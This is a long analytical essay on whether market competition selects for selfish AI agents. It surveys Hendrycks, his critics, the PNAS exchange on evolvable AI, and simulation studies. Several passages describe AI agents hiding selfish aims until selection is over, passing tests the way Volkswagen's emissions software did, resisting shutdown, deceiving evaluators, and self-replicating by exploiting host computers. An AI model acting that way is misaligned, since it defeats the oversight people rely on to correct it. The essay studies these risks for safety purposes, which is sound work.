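# Designing AI motivations to resist natural selection for selfishness

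## Why competition might select for selfish AIs, and who disagrees

Natural selection is the process by which variants that leave more copies of themselves become more common. The idea comes from biology, but researchers have also applied it to languages, firms, technologies and artificial intelligence. If companies keep and copy the AI systems that do best against rivals, the systems in use some years from now may reflect what competition rewards more than what their designers intended. One proposed safeguard is to give AI agents (systems that pursue goals by taking actions with little supervision) motivations that keep them cooperative under this pressure. Whether that can work depends partly on how strong the pressure is and which traits it favors.

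The best-known argument that competition favors selfish AIs comes from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development because competition among corporations and militaries erodes safety measures. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, and that altruism arises only in special circumstances that AI development does not provide. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. Even if some developers built altruistic agents, others would build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. Hendrycks proposes countering this with well-designed goals, constraints on what agents may do, and institutions that reward cooperation.

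### Conditions for selection, and what counts as selfish

Hendrycks takes his test for natural selection from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. The Lewontin conditions are variation (individuals differ), retention (later versions resemble earlier ones) and differential fitness (some variants spread faster than others). Neither these conditions nor the Price equation, the standard formula for how a trait's frequency changes over time, refers to genes. Hendrycks uses this to argue that the theory applies outside biology.

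Variation among AI agents seems almost certain, since companies, armies and private users want agents for different jobs and will give them different goals and limits. Traits can be retained without literal reproduction, because developers modify existing models, imitate rivals' models, and reuse architectures and datasets that worked before, even when they train a model from scratch. An AI design's fitness is how much people or machines copy, imitate or keep using it compared with other designs, and designs obviously differ in fitness. In an appendix, Hendrycks adds a stricter requirement that the trait must help cause the difference in spread. Honesty, for example, comes under selection only if it is part of the reason honest and dishonest agents spread at different rates.

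He defines selfishness just as broadly, as behavior that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. For example, the lancet liver fluke is a parasite with no intentions, but it behaves selfishly when it drives ants to the tips of grass blades, where cattle will eat them. An AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless can be selfish in this sense even if it has no internal representation of that person. An AI that pleads with its users not to turn it off can also be selfish, if the pleading keeps it running. Hendrycks also imagines two systems, one easy to deactivate and the other so entangled in daily operations that shutting it down would be painful. Operators will eventually switch off the first, while the second persists.

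In his clearest example, one company gives its agent the rule "never break the law" and a rival gives its agent the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The rival's agent may act lawfully nearly all the time, but it also has illegal options, so it has an advantage whenever a crime would be profitable and go unnoticed. Its owner gains on competitors, and other firms copy the looser rule, even if nobody set out to build a criminal agent. The size of this effect depends on how often such opportunities arise and how well the agent recognizes them. Where detection is good and fines are heavy, the extra options are worth little, and an agent that misjudges its chances could ruin its owner.

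Evolution has also produced a great deal of cooperation, and Hendrycks spends a section on why the same mechanisms would not protect humans from AIs:

- Reciprocity pays only while each side has something to offer. People cooperate with other people but seldom with ravens, and he expects AIs far more capable than any human to find little benefit in dealing with us.
- Kin selection favors helping relatives when relatedness exceeds the ratio of the helper's cost to the recipient's benefit. (Hendrycks prints the inequality the other way round, though his meaning is clear.) Humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs, so if kin selection operates on AIs at all, it will make them favor one another.
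- Group selection rewards groups whose members help each other. Once humans add nothing to a group's performance, groups made up only of AIs will beat mixed ones.
- Moral reasoning would protect people only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, if those truths happen to be good for humans, and if AIs that know them also act on them. Hendrycks thinks each of these is possible and that nobody should bet humanity's future on all of them together. An AI that reasoned its way to utilitarianism, for instance, might decide to replace humans with beings that turn the same energy into more pleasure.

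Most of Hendrycks's argument concerns AIs that have far surpassed humans. It deals much less with the period when people still pay for AI systems, test them and decide which ones to keep, and his critics have focused on that period.

### Breeding or blind selection

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich published the most detailed objection, *The Selfish Machine?*, in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. They grant that AI development meets the Lewontin conditions but deny that much follows, because the conditions are minimal and processes ranging from textbook Darwinian evolution to marginal cases satisfy them. To place AI in that range, they borrow a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who compares evolving populations along dimensions such as how faithfully traits are copied and how smooth the path is from one design to a better one. AI development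 looks atypical on several of these. Developers take ideas from competitors as well as from their own earlier products, so lines of descent mix, and they sometimes replace a design wholesale. The most important difference for Boudry and Friederich is that the people doing the selecting have some foresight about what they want.

Boudry and Friederich therefore think domestication is the better comparison. They define it as evolution in which people control which variants reproduce. Breeders selected many kinds of dog for meekness, low aggression and obedience, and they killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from breeding. This process involved variation, heredity and differential reproduction, yet its outcome was close to the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are in the same position. People decided what to build, approve and release; GPT-4 did not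 produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and spreading slightly different copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich expect people to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking.

They therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". When he shows that AIs will undergo it, he uses the minimal definition, which covers dog breeding. When he predicts what it will produce, he relies on the record of blind selection in animals nobody bred, such as lions that kill their rivals' cubs and cuckoos that trick other birds into raising their young. In their view, the meaning of "selfish" shifts too. One can describe cocker spaniel genes as using floppy ears to manipulate breeders into copying them, but we can't infer from this whether the dog will bite.

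Hendrycks had partly anticipated the charge. His appendix explains why he ignores the line between artificial and natural selection: people under competitive pressure do not choose freely. They pick whatever keeps them competitive, and this often differs from what they would pick for safety. If someone selects an AI because it competes better, he sees no reason to withhold the name of natural selection, and on this view "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". He adds that breeding against selfish traits does little good while others remain free to breed for them, and that it often comes too late once people depend on a system. (He also quotes Godfrey-Smith, who wrote that artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about biology, and reply that the distinction makes all the difference when one wants to predict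 whether AIs will be selfish.)

I do not think either side wins this outright, but the exchange does narrow the claim.

The lions and cuckoos are weak evidence of what buyers and engineers will do to software, because the selection that shaped those animals was blind. Without them, Hendrycks's competitive argument still stands as a claim that firms trying to beat each other in the market will keep choosing agents whose behavior harms other people.

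Hendrycks and his critics Boudry and Friederich use different historical examples to argue about how market competition will shape AI. Hendrycks cites the history of AI itself, in which developers gave up transparency for better performance. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect, but the deep learning systems that replaced such programs are far harder to understand. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power, which became safer over decades of competition. Airlines that neglect safety lose passengers and are held liable in court, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But their argument requires that consumer demand for safety, strict regulation and liability law set the selection pressures. They also concede that AI has a much wider range of uses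 than a reactor and that its makers understand it less well. Harm from AI may also be harder to detect than a plane crash, since an agent that quietly misleads its customers may never produce an event that anyone can trace back to it.

An agent that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness until selection was over. Boudry and Friederich call this argument nearly circular, since an agent must already have selfish aims to have a reason to hide them. They are right that concealment cannot explain how selfishness first arises, but it could preserve selfish aims that arose in another way, such as through a flaw in training. They accept that this might end in catastrophe and deny only that natural selection would be the cause.

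Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that "domesticated" AI is not necessarily safe. An army that breeds AI for lethality, for example, has fully domesticated it. They also expect the dangers Hendrycks describes if AIs "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money.

### What people would choose to copy

The economist Tyler Cowen had made a similar point soon after Hendrycks's paper came out, in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 percent, and asked why such a strong claim rested on verbal argument when evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models. He wanted any such model to include two things. First, people will, at least early on, reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, and few want a ruthless assistant or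 employee. Second, people can write incentive contracts for AIs, as they do for workers. In the standard theory, an agent that is indifferent to risk can bear the full consequences of its own work, which aligns its interests with its employer's. An agent that dislikes risk will shirk somewhat, and if AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them.

Cowen was right that Hendrycks gave users' choices little systematic treatment. But AIs that please people may not serve them well. Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful among the traits that could raise an AI's fitness, and he warns that training on human approval can reward AIs for telling users what they want to hear. A model of the kind Cowen asked for would have to account for this difference. More than three years later, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) still described the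 arguments on this subject as "largely made in the abstract", although formal work had begun to appear, including the model in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026).

### The exchange over evolvable AI

The dispute reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2026, when the virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry published a paper on what they call evolvable AI. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, defines this as AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without such control.

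This is close to the distinction between domestication and ferality, and the trio disagree with Boudry and Friederich about how reassuring it is. Boudry quotes the trio's objections at length and answers them in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay he later condensed into a commentary for PNAS. The trio argue that farmers selected animals for traits like milk or coat color, which left the farmers' advantage in intelligence untouched, while developers select AI for cognitive capacity, "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry replies that decades of selection made chess programs far stronger than any grandmaster and no harder to control. This shows that a system can be highly capable without having a drive to dominate. But a chess program has no model of the people who run it, and Boudry and Friederich themselves expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems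 that do.

The trio also doubt that anyone controls the breeding. When developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can copy and modify it. Even if the original firm selected for docility, platforms that later use the model may select for engagement or for evading filters, and attackers may select for offensive capability. Boudry answers that breeding doesn't require central control, since medieval farmers produced their crop varieties without it. He adds that a diversity of tastes should make it less likely that all AIs converge on one dangerous type. He compares engagement bait to cigarettes, where the harm is real and comes from the sellers' profit motive.

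That answer puts the blame in the right place, but much of the worry remains. By Hendrycks's definition, an agent that spreads by getting its users hooked behaves selfishly, no matter who wanted the profit. Boudry considers this use of "selfish" empty because the purposes still belong to humans. But anyone designing an agent's motivations has to deal with the same pressure toward manipulation, whether or not the behavior is called selfish.

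Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see current research edging toward the ecosystem scenario. Their leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the better ones produce offspring. Boudry points out that human-made coding tests largely decide which agents reproduce, which makes the process breeding. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting and copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. The three acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that they open a route out of human control and that society should act before AI systems use it.

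The trio expect that once agents have escaped, any imperfect attempt to contain them will select for agents that evade it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this and expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AIs hunting the feral ones. The trio also differ from *The Selfish Machine?* on what happens when lineages borrow traits from each other. Boudry and Friederich think this borrowing makes AI evolution less Darwinian. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, an account of the PNAS paper, says it makes AI evolution faster, because an AI could work out what it needs to survive and then find code that does it, somewhat as bacteria pick up resistance genes from distant species.

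The part of the exchange most relevant to designed motivations is about what breeders can observe. Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AIs "phenotypically", by outward behavior, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. His earlier paper with Friederich gives the less reassuring example of potato varieties that became poisonous during breeding.

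His two essays are hard to reconcile on deception. In the later one, he argues that a language model has no stake in deceiving anyone because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. In the earlier one, he argues that deception lowers a model's fitness because laboratories retrain models that show it. If the earlier claim is true, propagation does depend on deception, or at least on whether it is detected. Retraining would remove the deception that laboratories detect and leave the rest, which is the difficulty Müller and colleagues raise about judging by behavior.

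Boudry and the trio disagree less in practice than in theory. The trio invoke the precautionary principle, which says that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying protection against grave harm. Boudry thinks the principle has a poor record, citing opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, but he supports the trio's proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In a letter to the same journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) add that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

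All of these writers regard AIs that copy themselves outside human control as dangerous. They disagree about what happens when people still control the copying, where the outcome depends on what those people select for and how much of an agent's conduct they can observe. Buyers who want obedient agents, and can distinguish them from agents that only look obedient, exert the kind of selection pressure that produced tame dogs. But if buyers look only at quarterly results, they may end up favoring the agent instructed not to get caught.

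## What Hendrycks proposes: goals, constraints and institutions

In the abstract of his paper, Hendrycks calls the first of his remedies the careful design of AI agents' "intrinsic motivations". The phrase suggests goals that an agent pursues for their own sake. In the body of the paper, however, he writes mainly about objectives, meaning what developers reward an agent for during training. The two can come apart, because an agent may learn to earn the reward without acquiring the goal its developers had in mind. (Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards, use "intrinsic motivation" in another sense. For them it is a bonus that an agent generates for itself, for example when it reaches an unfamiliar situation, and it works somewhat like curiosity. Hendrycks is not discussing this.)

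Hendrycks does not expect goals, constraints or institutions to be enough on their own. He compares them to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together block the light as long as the holes do not line up. Distancing, masks and vaccines work this way in a pandemic.

### Objectives and the moral parliament

Rewards often produce something other than what the person offering them wanted. Hendrycks describes a dog in Paris that received a steak in 1908 after saving a child from drowning in the Seine. The dog kept rescuing children and getting steaks until people realized that it was pushing the children in. AI agents find similar loopholes. One agent that earned points for hitting targets along a boat-racing course learned to circle past the same three targets. It rammed other boats, caught fire and never finished, but outscored the agents that ran the course in order.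 Competition makes such loopholes more dangerous because the agents that exploit them look the most successful and so get copied.

Objectives can also do harm even when they work as intended, which Hendrycks calls value erosion. An agent trained to be helpful could leave people unable to manage without it. One trained to persuade could weaken a society's shared sense of what is true. A good artificial companion could displace friends and partners, and its users would resist switching it off even if it became dangerous. Designers might also lock in today's moral errors. The objectives of an advanced AI built in the 1960s would have reflected the racism and sexism of the time, and present norms probably have deep flaws too.

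To keep any one value from crowding out the rest, Hendrycks suggests that agents follow a moral parliament, a simulated vote in which each moral theory gets seats in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the agent does what they decide. In his example, utilitarians have 40 percent of the seats, Kantians 30 percent and virtue ethicists 30 percent. Utilitarians want the greatest total wellbeing, so they might propose replacing humans with digital minds that produce more of it from the same resources. Kantians would reject this outright because they hold that some acts, such as killing people, are wrong whatever their results, but they have no particular interest in making people's lives go well. So the utilitarians agree not to replace humans, and in return the AI maximizes human wellbeing. Hendrycks thinks people would fare much better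 under this deal than under either theory alone.

The virtue ethicists, who judge actions by the character they express, take no part in the bargain, but their votes decide whether the utilitarians need one. Under majority rule, replacement would fail by 60 to 40 if the virtue ethicists voted with the Kantians and pass by 70 to 30 if they voted with the utilitarians.

In his textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), Hendrycks favors proportional chances voting, under which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the vote. This stops a majority from ignoring everyone else and gives all delegates a reason to compromise. But if talks in the 40/30/30 parliament broke down and only the utilitarians voted for replacement, the AI would have a 40 percent chance of carrying it out.

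The textbook also explains why Hendrycks does not simply average the theories. In its example, Alex can save a friend's life by lying to a murderer. He gives 60 percent credence to utilitarianism, 30 percent to deontology (the family of duty-based theories that includes Kant's) and 10 percent to contractarianism, which grounds morality in hypothetical agreements. If the lie scores +500 under utilitarianism, −1,000 under deontology and +100 under contractarianism, the weighted sum is 300 − 300 + 10 = +10, and Alex should lie. But the scores are largely arbitrary, and a theory under which lying is infinitely bad would outweigh the others however unlikely it was.

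A parliament needs no common scale, but its decisions are hard to predict. The deontologists might persuade the contractarians, or all the delegates might agree that Alex should withhold the truth without lying. Hendrycks calls a parliament run by AIs speculative, partly because AIs might not understand the theories well enough to represent them. A parliament is also only a method for choosing an agent's values, so an agent that follows its decisions could still lose to one built purely to win.

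### Honesty, conscience and inspection

Developers can reward only the behavior they observe. Volkswagen installed software that changed how its engines ran during emissions tests, so its cars passed without being clean. Hendrycks expects that capable agents could do the same, behaving well under examination and waiting to act otherwise. He argues that societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations, yet both persist because people with such inclinations restrain them when they might get caught. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm wrote of such people that "their poison sacs remain intact". Even an agent with no hidden plan at the start might have slight selfish tendencies and discover only after its release, when it has more power, that selfishness serves its other goals.

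One response is to make agents honest, so that they assert only what they believe. People could then uncover a dangerous plan by asking about it. Confirming that an agent is honest would require reading its beliefs from its internal workings. Hendrycks supposes for the sake of argument that this is possible, but argues that an honest agent could still be dangerous. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, since a liar who believes the lie shows none of the usual signs. An agent that sincerely believed a harmful plan was good for humans would pass any test of honesty. If agents must pass such tests to survive, selection will favor those that are sincerely mistaken as well as those that behave well.

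An artificial conscience is a separate module that screens an agent's possible actions, whatever the agent believes or wants. It removes the morally unacceptable options, and the agent chooses from the rest. If the agent had planned to turn on people after its release, the module would block the harmful steps even with nobody watching. Hendrycks reports some success with early versions. To restrain a capable agent, however, the module must recognize harm in situations its designers never foresaw. It must also withstand the agent itself, which may have a reason to disable or fool it.

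Hendrycks also proposes that researchers reverse-engineer neural networks to find deception, and use other networks to inspect them automatically. He warns that the networks may remain too complex for people to understand.

Hendrycks takes the idea of a conscience from Boehm, who argued that it evolved in humans to steer them away from actions that would get them punished. On this account, having a conscience was an advantage because people punished those who lacked one. A company that removes its AI agent's conscience faces no such penalty unless somebody imposes it, and a conscience built as a separate module is easy to remove. Hendrycks ends his lecture slides on the paper by asking what domesticated humans. His answer is conscience together with "reverse dominance hierarchies", Boehm's term for groups that band together against would-be tyrants, and he models his plan for AI institutions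 on these groups.

### Why good agents do not make a safe population

Even if every developer gave its agent the right objective, the agents together could still produce a bad result, partly because their goals can conflict. In 2010, the US Department of Agriculture urged Americans to eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration, part of the same government, urged them to eat less saturated fat. An AI agent with a large task will likewise delegate parts of it to other agents, whose own goals, including staying in operation, may distort the original goal.

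Agents can also defeat a goal they share. Hendrycks uses economist Thomas Schelling's model, in which people move away unless more than a third of their neighbors belong to their own group. Nobody in the model wants segregation, but the neighborhoods become sharply segregated. In a war, leaders might see a 10 percent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they deploy them, and a 100 percent chance of losing the war if they hold back while the enemy deploys its own. Many would deploy them, even at the risk of human extinction. Giving the weapons better objectives would not remove the leaders' reason to take that risk.

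Hendrycks therefore proposes an AI Leviathan, a coalition of cooperating AIs, tied to humans, that restrains AIs which defect. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, who used it for a state with a monopoly on legitimate force. In the textbook, Hendrycks uses payoffs from the psychologist Steven Pinker to show how an enforcer changes incentives. Peace is worth 5 to each side, victory over a pacifist 10, defeat −100, and war −50 each. Attacking is then the better choice whatever the other side does, since 10 beats 5 and −50 beats −100. If the Leviathan fines a victorious aggressor 15 and each party to a war 200, attacking yields −5 or −250, and peace becomes the better choice in both cases. (His table for a world without an enforcer adds 100 in trade profits to the value of peace, which obscures the contrast.)

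An enforcer has to be stronger than anyone it fines. Hendrycks acknowledges that a Leviathan is useless against an agent more powerful than all the rest combined, and that power tends to concentrate. The AIs in the Leviathan might also collude against humans, so he wants their coalition to depend on people. He compares this to corals, which give protection and nutrients to the algae living inside them and may receive up to 90 percent of the organic material the algae make. But he has already argued that humans will have little to offer advanced AIs. One way around this is to build AIs that cannot function properly unless people are doing well. He calls this an artificial imposition that selection may eventually defeat, useful mainly for buying time. The plan also needs trustworthy AIs to begin with, so it cannot replace the work on objectives and constraints.

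Hendrycks recommends AI regulation modeled on US aviation, where an agency must approve new aircraft before they enter service. Fatalities in US commercial aviation fell by 95 percent over two decades. But many aviation rules came only after crashes, and he thinks AI rules must come before the first disaster. He also points to treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as evidence that rival states can agree to limit a shared danger.

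In his conclusion, Hendrycks adds that people should avoid granting AIs rights for the next several decades, and should avoid building AIs that can suffer or would deserve rights. A right not to be deactivated would take away people's main way to influence which AIs spread, before anyone knew which ones were safe. If developers built AIs that can suffer, perhaps without realizing it, withholding rights would become much harder to defend.

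### The price of scruples

Most of these measures put an agent's owner at some disadvantage. An agent that refuses to mislead customers loses some sales, and an agent with a conscience that vetoes profitable actions forgoes the profit. The main objection to the remedy's feasibility is that agents with such scruples lose to agents without them if selection among AIs is strong. Scrupulous agents can survive if selection is weak, but then the remedy is less needed.

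Hendrycks's own writing supports the pessimistic view. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, describes how safety-minded employees left OpenAI to found Anthropic and ended up adding to the competitive pressure. The paper concludes that their values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures". If committed people cannot keep their values in this market, values written into their products seem unlikely to fare better.

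Boudry and Friederich's domestication objection supports the other half of the dilemma. They doubt that selection by people with foresight will favor selfishness, even in a ruthless market. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, covers both possibilities. If equally intelligent agents were drawn at random from all possible designs and competed for scarce resources, ruthless strategies would probably win. But computing costs and reliance on earlier designs limit today's developers to a tiny fraction of those designs, so the first superintelligence will probably be a recognizable descendant of current models. That makes such a competition less likely, though it does not show that the designs within that fraction are safe.

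The dilemma is too simple in one respect, because selection can be strong or weak, and scruples can put an AI at a large or small disadvantage. Suppose that unscrupulous designs make up 1 percent of a population and spread 10 percent faster than the others in each generation. They become the majority in about 48 generations. If they spread only 1 percent faster, they need about 460. Such a delay might give regulators years to act if a generation is a product release, but hardly any time if AIs produce new versions of themselves within minutes, as Hendrycks thinks they could. Some scruples may bring no disadvantage, since customers will pay for an agent they can trust. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a formal model of when selection favors AI behavior that benefits humans.

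Hendrycks argues that several imperfect measures together do better than any one alone, and that companies and states must reduce competition itself. The first argument depends on the measures failing for different reasons. Three safeguards that each miss one dangerous agent in ten would together miss only one in a thousand if their failures were independent. However, an agent that can recognize when people are testing it might use that skill to get past training, honesty checks and a regulator's evaluation, and then three safeguards would do little better than one. Adding safeguards also makes safety more expensive, so a company under pressure saves more by cutting them. The proposal therefore depends mostly on reducing competition. Hendrycks urges nations and corporations to cooperate to "extinguish competitive pressures", a far larger undertaking than designing an agent.

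His later writing keeps the basic proposal and leans further in this direction. The textbook's chapter on collective action offers two ways to avoid extreme selfishness in AIs. One is to change the environment so that competition has less influence on what researchers and agents do. The other is to change what makes an AI fit, by selecting against the most harmful selfish behavior and for AIs that faithfully assist people, which could then help restrain other AIs. This comes close to the domestication his critics describe, except that Hendrycks treats it as something people have yet to bring about.

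Hendrycks (2026) also warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. In the earlier paper, he had feared that an AI would reason its way to the same conclusion. In November 2026, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, publicized a statement led by Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety on the risks Anthropic takes in developing AI.

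### Fitness convergence and the patient altruist

A well-designed motivation might not last if agents could rewrite themselves. Hendrycks imagines AIs that edit their own code and values until some value fitness directly. An agent that also cared about beauty, pleasure or people would spend resources on those things while its rivals spent everything on spreading. Eventually, all the competitive AIs would have fitness as their main goal. He calls this fitness convergence. It threatens every value, unlike value erosion, which threatens particular ones.

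In *Why might the future be good?*, an older work, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2013) argued that competition does not have this effect on agents that plan far enough ahead. Anyone who cares about the future has reason to survive, gather resources and fend off rivals, whatever they want the resources for. If an agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people faces a rival that wants only copies of itself, it will expand just as hard, or work with others to stop the rival, and use its share of the resources to make people happy later. Selection then favors patience, much as patient investors end up with more of the wealth, but it does not favor one agent's final goals over the other's.

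Christiano gives two reasons why history looks different. Animals, including humans, seldom work backward from distant goals, so evolution gave them direct drives to multiply and acquire. People also cannot reliably copy their values into their children, and a foundation's purpose drifts toward the values of the staff it hires. Machines might escape both limits. On this view, an altruistic AI has no need to edit itself into a fitness maximizer and has a strong reason to refuse, because its edited successor would never pursue the altruistic goals.

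In the most favorable setting, altruism would be almost no handicap. Two civilizations might send self-copying probes across the universe, one to create happy lives and the other only to expand. Instructions to create happiness on arrival would take up a tiny fraction of a probe's memory. If they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind its rival after ten billion light years. Error-correcting codes could keep the instructions intact through many rounds of copying. Because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach, the race would eventually end, and the altruists could then turn to creating happy lives.

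The argument is a good reply to fitness convergence as a claim about final goals, but it does much less for people who have to live through the competition. An altruist that competes as hard as a selfish agent may take the same jobs, mislead the same customers and resist shutdown just as firmly. Hendrycks defines selfishness by behavior alone, so by his definition this altruist is selfish until it stops competing. The argument also explains how goals could survive selection, but not how scruples could. The goal "help people eventually" barely restricts how an agent competes, while the rule "never break the law" excludes profitable actions now, so selection works against the kind of rule that would protect people in the meantime.

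People also could not tell a patient altruist from a selfish agent by watching it, since both do the same things for the same immediate reasons. Developers who select on behavior therefore could not favor the altruist. They might do better to avoid both and choose agents that accept limits today, even if those agents perform somewhat worse.

Christiano's argument also assumes that altruistic agents with stable values exist before selection has had much effect. When a commenter pressed him on this, Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways in the short term, particularly during a transition to machine intelligence, and that he had not addressed this. He thought people would probably manage the problem, with between 50 and 90 percent confidence. The commenter also doubted that the first agents with stable values would be efficient enough to survive competition with other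 designs. And competition among companies has no natural end like the edge of the reachable universe. Unless an institution ends or limits the race, an agent that puts off helping people until it is safe to stop competing may never help them.

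## What mathematical models and simulations show

Whether designed motivations last depends on how quickly competition erodes them and how quickly people can put them back. The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to extend natural selection beyond biology, separates these two effects. For a single generation it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is an agent's value for some trait, w is the number of successors it leaves, and z̄ and w̄ are the population averages. Δz̄ is the change in the average trait value from one generation to the next. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is negative when agents with more of the trait leave fewer successors. Δz is the average trait value of an agent's successors minus the agent's own, and E is the average over all agents.

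Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the agents help humans (z = 1) and leave an average of 0.9 copies each, while the other half do not (z = 0) and leave 1.1. The average number of copies, w̄, is 1. The covariance of w and z is the average of w × z (0.45) minus the product of their averages (0.5), or −0.05. If every copy has the same z as its parent, Δz is zero and the helpful share falls from 50 to 45 percent in one generation. After ten generations it would be about 12 percent.

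The selfish agents' descendants make up 55 percent of the new generation. Now suppose that developers retrain one in eleven of them to help humans. This converts 5 percent of the population and brings the helpful share back to 50 percent. The covariance term is still −0.05, but retraining adds 0.05 through the Δz term.

Developers would have to find the selfish descendants and repeat this every generation. They could instead change which agents get copied. If customers or regulators favored helpful agents enough that both kinds left one copy each, the covariance would be zero and no agents would need retraining. Hendrycks's remedy combines both approaches, since designing motivations changes each new generation and building institutions changes which agents spread. But the Price equation is true by definition, so predicting how many copies each kind of agent will leave requires a model of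 how they compete.

### Imperfect prices and imperfect tests

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) presents an early model of the kind Cowen had asked for. In its economy, firms own machines whose software divides output between new machines and goods for people. Each new machine gets a copy of the software of the machine that built it. The efficient machine makes exactly one replacement and turns the rest of its output into goods. People cannot rewrite the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets.

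If buyers understand the software perfectly, market prices can keep the efficient machine dominant. Buyers pay nothing for machines that make too many copies, so firms have no reason to power the extra production, and those machines do not spread. But if buyers see only a noisy signal of what a machine has produced, even one with very little noise, the only stable outcome is that machines make nothing but more machines and people consume nothing.

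Very small deviations cause this collapse. A machine that makes slightly too many copies has a slight reproductive advantage, but its signal is almost the same as an efficient machine's, so its price barely falls. As the deviation gets smaller, the penalty shrinks much faster than the advantage. The result therefore depends on software being able to become selfish by arbitrarily small steps, and on firms not retraining it. A firm that reinstalled the original software from time to time could undo the drift before it went far.

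*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies selection by tests instead of prices. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has an alignment test score and a true value to the world. Models with higher scores leave more descendants. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm, whether or not anything intends to deceive.

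About 35 percent of beliefs were deceptive at the end when test scores were unrelated to true value, up from an expected starting share of about a quarter, and none were when scores tracked true value perfectly. The strength of selection mattered much less. The final deceptive share stayed between 19 and 21 percent as reproduction came to depend more heavily on test scores.

In a more complex version of the simulation, Eicher tried several countermeasures. Rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' true value. Improving the evaluators reduced deception but lowered test scores, which Eicher considers economically costly. Only combining both measures with random mutation reduced deception (by about 9 percentage points) and raised true value without lowering scores. Eicher did not test these measures in pairs, so some part of the combination may be unnecessary.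 The simulation also assumes that harm affects reproduction only through the test, whereas in practice a harmful product may lose customers or face a recall.

### Agents that police one another

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, removes human control altogether and asks whether AI agents could keep one another helpful. He simulates a farming game with language-model agents and also analyzes it with equations. The game has 100 farms, half growing barley and half hops. In each round, a farm chooses a seed, meets a farm with the other crop and decides whether to trade. If both agree, they make beer. Each farm then sends some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Forty farms die every round, and the farms that invested most have the best chance of taking over the vacant plots. A new farm inherits its parent's constitution.

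The constitutions also change between rounds. A language model revises each one in light of the farm's latest results, and with a probability of 25 percent it first rewrites one principle from scratch. A constitution can hold at most ten principles and is the farm's only memory, so notes about which seeds grow well compete for space with commitments to humans. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made all the decisions. Chassang ran the game ten times, for 100 rounds each, from each of four starting constitutions:

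- Simple altruists return at least 50 percent of their beer to humans and trade with anyone.
- First-order enforcers also return 50 percent, but refuse to trade with farms that do not commit to returning at least 40 percent.
- Recursive enforcers also refuse partners that are not selective about their own partners, and they expect those partners to have this same rule.
- Pragmatic enforcers follow the recursive rules only while sharing is common. If farms returned less than 40 percent on average in the last round, they accept any partner that returns something. They return 50 percent of their own beer when the partner commits to sharing and 30 percent otherwise.

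| Starting constitution | Share of beer returned | Total beer returned | Total beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple altruists | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| First-order enforcers | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Recursive enforcers | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcers | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

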